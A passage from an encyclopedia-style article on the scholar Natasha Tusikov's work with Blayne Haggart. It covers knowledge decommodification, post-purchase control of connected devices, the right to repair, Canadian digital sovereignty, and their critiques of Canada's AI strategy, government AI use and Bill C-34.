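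The authors take this as evidence that more or better data cannot solve the problem. The Amazon case supports a narrower conclusion, that a company may be unable to tell whether it has solved the problem. All measurements are partial, yet a heart rate is good enough for many medical purposes. The authors accept this when they say that the trouble lies in the purposes for which people collect data and in unjustified faith in it. They worry less that algorithms will predict human behaviour perfectly than that officials and executives will act as if algorithms could. A person can lose a loan or a job because of an inaccurate prediction as easily as an accurate one.

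### Who owns a connected device?

The seventh chapter discusses Tusikov's work on post-purchase control and explains the legal basis for that control. Someone who buys a connected tractor owns the machine but gets only a licence to use its software. The manufacturer usually holds the copyright in that software, and the licence can forbid the owner to copy or change it, which many repairs require. In many countries it is also illegal to break the digital locks that protect the software. The tractor stays connected to the manufacturer's servers, so the company can enforce its terms remotely. John Deere has shut down construction equipment in China this way when buyers missed payments.

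Data also gives the manufacturer an advantage. The chemical and seed company Bayer tells farmers who use its Climate FieldView platform that they own their farm data. But the licence requires them to let the company use the data, and the company owns any analysis or recommendations it produces. One farm's soil readings have limited value alone, but the company can turn readings from thousands of farms into advice that it sells back to farmers. Owning the raw data therefore gives a farmer little control. Privacy law also handles this case badly, because the data is mostly about fields rather than people.

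Some legal scholars have called these changes the "end of ownership" or a new "digital serfdom". Haggart and Tusikov think such claims may be somewhat overstated, and point out that farmers, hospitals and others are fighting for a right to repair.

### Knowledge decommodification

The book's main proposal is knowledge decommodification, the idea that society should not treat knowledge simply as a good to be bought and sold. It builds on the political economist Karl Polanyi, who in 1944 described labour, land and money as fictitious commodities and warned that an unlimited market in them would destroy society. Haggart and Tusikov add knowledge to his list. They want intellectual property rights to be shorter and narrower. They also want strict limits on trade in data and a rule that organizations use data only for the purpose for which they collected it.

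In their example of a smart speaker, that rule allows the company to use a recording of someone's question to answer it, but not to sell advertising or to guess the person's personality or health from the sound of their voice. It is unclear whether keeping the recordings to help the device understand regional accents would count as the original purpose. This would improve the service for many customers, but it would also make the company's product more valuable.

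Haggart and Tusikov recognize that deciding what is in people's interests is political. They propose democratic control, modelled on Barcelona, whose smart-city program aimed to give residents collective oversight of sensor data. Residents accepted measurements of noise and pollution when the purpose was clear. Neighbours can meet to discuss their noise sensors, but the owners of a smart speaker are scattered across many countries and have no common government, so national regulators would probably have to decide for them.

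Keeping data out of circulation can also be the wrong choice. During the pandemic, the government of British Columbia at first refused, on privacy grounds, to give Indigenous communities medical data about their own members. The communities wanted to use the data to benefit the people it described, which is the kind of use decommodification is meant to encourage. The authors therefore support Indigenous data sovereignty, under which communities control data about themselves, and "group privacy" to supplement individual rights.

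Haggart and Tusikov admit that their proposal may seem "almost utopian", and that many people will see any limit on using knowledge as a threat to prosperity or security. Companies might invest less in new drugs, for example, if patents protected them less. Haggart and Tusikov reply that countries already restrict markets in labour and the use of the environment without abolishing business or innovation. They also cite the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that governments pay for much of the riskiest research while private firms capture an unfair share of the rewards. In their view, current intellectual property rules often protect established companies from competitors and so discourage innovation.

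The comparison with labour law shows that limits are possible, but not how strict they should be. Mazzucato's argument is strongest for early research and leaves open who would pay for later work, such as large drug trials. But the authors do not propose to abolish patents. They suggest compulsory licences for urgently needed products such as vaccines and clean technologies, and they want governments to adopt new intellectual property laws only if evidence shows they would improve the spread and use of knowledge.

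The plan's reliance on the state is a harder problem, because the book also portrays the state as an eager user of surveillance. Haggart and Tusikov answer that campaigners can influence governments and companies but cannot govern, and that businesses have little reason to limit a market they profit from. They want governments to develop their own expertise, submit to democratic oversight and stop using automated systems to decide who is eligible for services in areas such as immigration and social assistance. They concede that it is an open question whether governments have the skills, resources and desire to regulate the digital economy this way.

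## Fellowships and public writing on Canadian technology policy, 2018 to 2026

Tusikov has held fellowships in Canada, Australia and Germany alongside her post at York. York University describes her in 2026 as a senior fellow of the Balsillie School of International Affairs (BSIA) in Waterloo, Ontario, and a visiting fellow with the Justice and Technoscience Lab at RegNet, where she did her doctorate. Another version of her biography on the same page calls her a "research fellow" at RegNet, and BSIA's own page lists her only as "BSIA Fellow". York University's *#IWD2020 Spotlight on Natasha Tusikov* (2020) lists her as a current senior fellow at the University of Duisburg-Essen's Centre for Global Cooperation Research in Germany.

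The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank also in Waterloo, has published many of her essays, but her biographies at York and the Balsillie School of International Affairs (BSIA) list no CIGI fellowship. CIGI's author note on one of her 2025 essays does not list one either, but it also leaves out her BSIA fellowship, so the omission alone proves little. Haggart is a CIGI senior fellow. CIGI and BSIA are easy to confuse because BSIA is, according to its *Annual Report 2022-23*, an equal collaboration among CIGI, the University of Waterloo and Wilfrid Laurier University.

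### Consultations and platform rules

CIGI commissioned a report from Tusikov and Haggart in 2018, *Implementing a National Data Strategy: The Need for Innovative Public Consultations*. The federal government was consulting Canadians on such a strategy that year. In The Hill Times, an Ottawa political newspaper, Tusikov praised the decision to ask for public input but found significant shortcomings in the process. In a May 2021 article about the new federal data commissioner, she wrote that the 2018 consultations had focused too narrowly on the economy and innovation, and that the government should consider data from a human-rights perspective. In a hypothetical plan to share hospital records with a start-up, for example, that perspective would lead officials to consider whether patients could refuse, as well as how the records could help the company.

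Her essays for CIGI began in June 2021 and mostly concern online platforms. That September, she and Haggart wrote a three-part series on why arguments about free speech derail debates over internet regulation. In 2022, writing alone, she argued that removing extremists from platforms does not solve the problem of extremist content, and that online hate already curbs people's expression. She also asked whether regulating digital payments could help reduce gun violence. *Chokepoints* covers a similar subject. Her main objection there was to secret and unaccountable procedures, so she could support payment rules that a legislature had made in public without contradicting herself.

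### Repair and national security

In the 2020 interview, Tusikov said that Canada had not yet had a debate like the American one over the right to repair, the freedom to fix software-enabled goods oneself or to choose an independent repairer. This right requires manufacturers to supply parts, tools, manuals and diagnostic software at reasonable prices. She argued for it in *The Conversation* in 2023 and extended the argument to digital infrastructure in a CIGI essay in January 2024. That November, Canada amended its Copyright Act so that repairers may legally break the digital locks on many consumer goods to diagnose and fix them.

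In *The Right to Repair Is Vital to National Security and Sovereignty* (2025), Tusikov extended the right-to-repair argument from consumer goods to fighter jets. Canada was planning to buy F-35s from the American company Lockheed Martin, which controls the aircraft's software updates and stops even trained military personnel from making most repairs. The US military has the same problem. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, criticized the military's heavy reliance on contractors and found that F-35 repairs took 141 days on average.

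Her larger worry was that President Donald Trump, who had threatened to annex Canada, might press Lockheed Martin to disable Canadian jets. The company denies that the F-35 has a "kill switch". Tusikov replied that nobody needs one, because the aircraft depends on software upgrades that the United States controls. Repair manuals would not remove that dependence, and she acknowledged that even if the contractors allowed government repairs, the larger problem would be that the United States was no longer a trusted ally. The F-35 case therefore supports buying a different aircraft more than it supports a right to repair.

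Her other main example fits the right to repair more closely. In spring 2022, a Polish manufacturer used digital locks in its trains' software to keep them from restarting after routine maintenance by an independent company. The trains stood idle until the repair company hired hackers to remove the locks, and the manufacturer later sued the hackers. No hostile foreign government was involved, and a country that bought only from its own manufacturers could have the same problem.

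Tusikov wanted the other provinces to follow Quebec and stop manufacturers from voiding a warranty when a customer uses an independent repairer. She also pointed out that people in rural and remote communities may have to travel far to reach an authorized repair shop.

### Digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty is a country's capacity to set and enforce its own rules for the digital systems it depends on. Tusikov wrote about it in Policy Options, an online policy magazine, in May 2025, soon after a federal election returned Prime Minister Mark Carney's government. Canada relied on American companies for cloud services, app stores, search and much else, which potentially put those systems under US government control. She wanted Canada to become able to build, operate and govern its own infrastructure, and she looked to Europe for models. The Dutch parliament had called for an end to the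 use of American cloud services for government data, and a group of academics had drawn up EuroStack, a plan for European alternatives at every level from computer chips to cloud computing.

She also wanted Canada to keep digital laws that American companies disliked. The US trade representative had criticized three of them: a tax on digital services, a law requiring platforms to compensate news organizations, and a law extending Canadian content rules to streaming services. Tusikov wrote that Canadians might disagree about whether these laws worked, but the country had to be able to make them. She was right about the pressure from the United States, and later in 2025 the Canadian government chose to withdraw the digital services tax to advance trade negotiations.

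In August she wrote in *The Hill Times* that Canada had also long depended, less visibly, on the work of American regulators and research institutions, and could no longer count on it after the Trump administration's deep cuts to government agencies.

### The case against the AI strategy

In autumn 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence, gave a 28-member task force one month to gather ideas for a new national AI strategy. He also invited the public to contribute and called the exercise a "30-day national sprint". Tusikov and Haggart criticized the sprint in Policy Options that November.

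They began from the view that the United States was becoming an authoritarian country that threatened Canada's economy and autonomy. They thought the Canadian government was treating a lasting break as a trade dispute that would end with a return to normal relations. They considered American technology firms "beholden to the Trump administration", so Canada could not rely on them to uphold Canadian law. Their best evidence was a Microsoft executive's admission to the French Senate that American companies would comply with US government demands regardless of other countries' laws. Canada is exposed to such demands no matter who is president, though a US government with contempt for the courts may be more likely to make use of that exposure.

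Tusikov gave a more concrete example in a February 2026 article for Policy Options. The United States had imposed sanctions on Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the International Criminal Court, because she and other judges had authorized an investigation into alleged war crimes in Afghanistan, including by the US military. Prost lost all her credit cards and her Apple, Google and Amazon accounts. She lost these services through open government sanctions rather than the informal agreements used against counterfeit sellers in *Chokepoints*, but both measures depended on a few American companies that people everywhere need.

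Tusikov and Haggart also argued that no 30-day sprint could produce sound ideas in the public interest, because AI raises too many political, economic, social and environmental questions. The government received more than 11,000 submissions and, according to the University of Ottawa, used an AI platform to translate and summarize them. The number of submissions does not resolve the criticism, which was about time for deliberation. After the consultation, the government took about seven more months to publish the strategy, so officials had considerably longer to deliberate than the public did. Other critics thought the advisory group leaned too far towards industry, Narcity reported in *National artificial intelligence strategy to be released next week, Carney says*.

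### One Cohere deal or two?

The article's third complaint was about Cohere, a Toronto AI company. Tusikov and Haggart wrote that Canada had signed a C$240 million deal with Cohere in the summer "to enhance operations within the public service". They argued that Cohere had a conflict of interest in identifying where the government should use AI, because it sells AI.

The Government of Canada had two deals with Cohere. On 20 March 2025 it announced that it had finalized an investment of up to C$240 million in Cohere's C$725 million project to bring computing capacity to Canada (Government of Canada, 2025). The agreement on the public service, a memorandum of understanding, came on 19 August (Government of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025). BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* described it as non-binding,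 and a government spokesperson said it had no "financial component", according to North Shore News.

Considering the deals separately weakens the complaint but does not refute it. The government was not paying Cohere C$240 million to find uses for AI in its departments. But a company that helps find such uses for free may hope to sell the products later, and the government has reason to want a company it has invested in to succeed. The strength of the complaint depends largely on whether Cohere recommends uses or only supplies tools for uses officials have already chosen. Cohere declined to give reporters any details of the work, and Solomon's office did not answer questions about it.

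The article's complaint about sovereignty applies to the March deal. Cohere's partner in the new data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, is CoreWeave, a New Jersey cloud company. Tusikov and Haggart could not see how an American provider would make Canada's data more independent. They also cited a KPMG survey of Canadian public servants, 94 percent of whom said Canadian data used in large language models must stay in the country. The Cambridge centre could meet that demand even if Washington could still give orders to CoreWeave, so the survey supports a weaker safeguard than Tusikov and Haggart wanted.

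### Can anyone trust the output?

In November, Tusikov and Haggart wrote of generative AI, the kind behind chatbots: "By design, its outputs can never be trusted." In April 2026 they wrote that its output "can never be fully trusted", which is easier to defend. They reasoned that such a program predicts likely next words from patterns in its training data, so it produces false statements by the same process as true ones.

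People can still check the result by other means. If a chatbot writes a spreadsheet formula, for example, an official can test it on several sets of figures whose correct totals are already known. The official then relies more on the tests than on the chatbot, so the November claim is too strong.

Members of the public are in a weaker position because they often cannot tell whether a chatbot's answer about a benefit or a tax rule is false, and may act on it before anybody notices. The November article in Policy Options gave the example of Air Canada, which was held liable in 2024 for incorrect ticket information from its chatbot. It also cited a Leger poll in which 64 percent of respondents said they might trust AI for simple household tasks, but only 31 percent for legal help.

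### Contracts, encryption and exit plans

Other writers think Canada can protect its sovereignty without replacing American suppliers. Lawrence Zhang argues that contracts and encryption can protect it without Canadian-owned infrastructure, according to Policy Options' *Canada’s digital sovereignty debate overlooks software risks* (2026). Encryption can keep a cloud company from reading a file if only the customer holds the key, but it can't make the company keep its service running. A contract can promise continued service, but the Microsoft testimony suggests that an American government order would override that promise.

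Bruce Tong, a former banker who writes on AI and public finance, offered a fuller alternative in Policy Options in June 2026. Canada would keep using large American cloud companies, but for critical services it would insist on legal control, the right to audit, and the ability to move the work elsewhere. A hospital could then leave its AI supplier without interrupting patients' care. Tong would set aside part of each contract's value as a "portability reserve" to pay for migration tools and backup capacity. A supplier that met these conditions could have its head office anywhere.

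This answers much of Tusikov's concern when one company raises its prices, fails or withdraws. It works less well if Washington puts pressure on several American companies at once, because a hospital that leaves one may only be able to move to another. Tong recognizes that a right to leave is of little use without an alternative supplier, and wants Ottawa to arrange electricity and computing capacity with the provinces. The two therefore largely agree that Canada needs some capacity of its own, but differ over how much and over how likely a general cut-off is. Tong calls a complete break with allied AI suppliers unaffordable and unnecessary.

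In her February article, Tusikov proposed Canadian or shared substitutes for specific American services: email, messaging, video conferencing, payment and consumer cloud storage. France was already creating its own video-conferencing tool, and the Netherlands was developing an open-source alternative to Microsoft's products. She contrasted this with Carney's promises at Davos, where he had spoken of avoiding a choice between "hegemons and hyperscalers". The previous December, Microsoft, one of the hyperscalers, or largest cloud companies, had promised to invest more than C$7.5 billion in Canada and to defend the country's digital sovereignty. Tusikov called that pledge toothless. She also objected that Canada had signed an AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy, while calling for coalitions of democracies.

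### AI in public services

On 30 April 2026 Tusikov and Haggart published another article in Policy Options, this time about the government's own use of AI. *The Tyee* republished it in May as *Mark Carney Thinks AI Will Save Money. It Will Also Cost Lives*. The government wanted to deploy AI widely while cutting 28,000 jobs by 2029. Tusikov and Haggart were sceptical about the savings, noting that the Phoenix payroll system was supposed to save C$70 million a year, but attempts to fix it had so far cost C$4.34 billion.

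In one of their cases, the immigration department rejected a woman's application for permanent residence, saying that her job duties did not match the experience she claimed. A generative AI tool had got those duties wrong. The department says in its AI strategy that such tools do not reject applications or recommend rejection, and it rates document summaries as low risk. Tusikov and Haggart replied that this distinction helps nobody if an official relies on a false summary. The case supports them, since the error caused harm without any need for decision-making software.

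Their other examples involve different technology. In Australia's "robodebt" program, an algorithm wrongly linked 450,000 people to welfare fraud. In Quebec, a 2025 overhaul of social assistance introduced algorithms to help determine eligibility and ended the practice of having one agent follow each file. A man killed himself after staff wrongly told him he was ineligible. The authors say the lack of an agent who knew his situation made the mistake worse, which suggests that the reorganization of the work was at least as much a problem as the software. In November they had complained that Ottawa used "AI" as an umbrella term for very different technologies, and their own examples are open to a similar objection.

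The examples do have understaffing and distance from the public in common, and the article is strongest on this point. Tusikov and Haggart argue that having a person supervise the system, the "human in the loop" that governments often promise, is not enough. People tend to treat computer output as authoritative, and a worker with too many files has less time to question it. Workers who rely on the tools may also lose the skills to notice mistakes. Checking every result carefully takes skilled labour, so a department that cuts staff because it has bought AI may remove the people who would have made the AI safe to use. Tusikov and Haggart still allow that the tools may help in specific circumstances, if officials decide case by case and do not start from the need to cut costs.

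### The published strategy and Bill C-34

Carney launched the strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026, although Solomon had first promised it by the end of 2025. According to the Prime Minister's Office (2026), it aims to add C$200 billion in economic growth and 250,000 AI-related jobs over five years, and to raise AI adoption from just over 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034. It also includes plans for a public supercomputer and investment in Canadian-controlled computing. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada’s AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reported that Conservatives and independent experts called the document "very short on details".

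The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) shares part of Tusikov's diagnosis. It describes the country as "over-exposed to foreign economic and political powers" and Canada's own computing capacity as being at an early stage. It differs from her more sharply on trust. It cites a study that ranked Canada 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and treats low trust and low literacy as the main constraints on wider use. Training may help people who distrust AI because they do not understand it, but it would not help the immigration applicant, who had good grounds for distrust.

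The government also promised an online safety regime for users of social media and chatbots, and Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, covers both. It would create an independent regulator, bar people under 16 from social media and place a "duty to act responsibly" on companies. Tusikov had proposed an independent digital regulator in May 2025, but she and Haggart criticized the bill in Policy Options in July 2026 because companies would choose their own safeguards under the duty and the government would judge them only afterwards.

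Tusikov and Haggart based their objection partly on Braithwaite's idea of "responsive regulation", in which enforcement begins with education and shaming and moves on to sanctions and prosecution if bad behaviour continues. A gentle start suits a company that is willing to comply or confused about the rules. They placed X, Meta and Google closer to sanctions and prosecution because of their record, which includes Facebook's part in the genocide in Myanmar. They also compared social media companies to tobacco companies, whose main product is harmful. The comparison fits the business of profiting from harmful posts better than it fits social media use as a whole, which includes keeping in touch with relatives.

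Tusikov and Haggart proposed rules for the platforms' business practices. A regulator could require recommendation algorithms to slow the spread of discriminatory material, and restrict the collection and sale of personal data. It could also push companies towards subscriptions or advertising based on what a person is looking at rather than on a personal profile. Such rules would make it less profitable to keep people online regardless of the harm. They would also provoke more resistance from the companies and the U.S. government, and Tusikov and Haggart describe the Canadian government as reluctant to regulate powerful American firms.

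York University's *Criminology Faculty Publications* lists a 2025 article by Tusikov on "humanitarian femtech", which draws on funded research into the governance of period-tracking apps. It also lists *Resisting Surveillance Through Data Visibility and Invisibility* under her name for 2026. This special issue of *Surveillance & Society* covers period-tracking apps, workplace surveillance, Ring doorbells and facial recognition. York's entry does not show whether she edited the issue or contributed to it.
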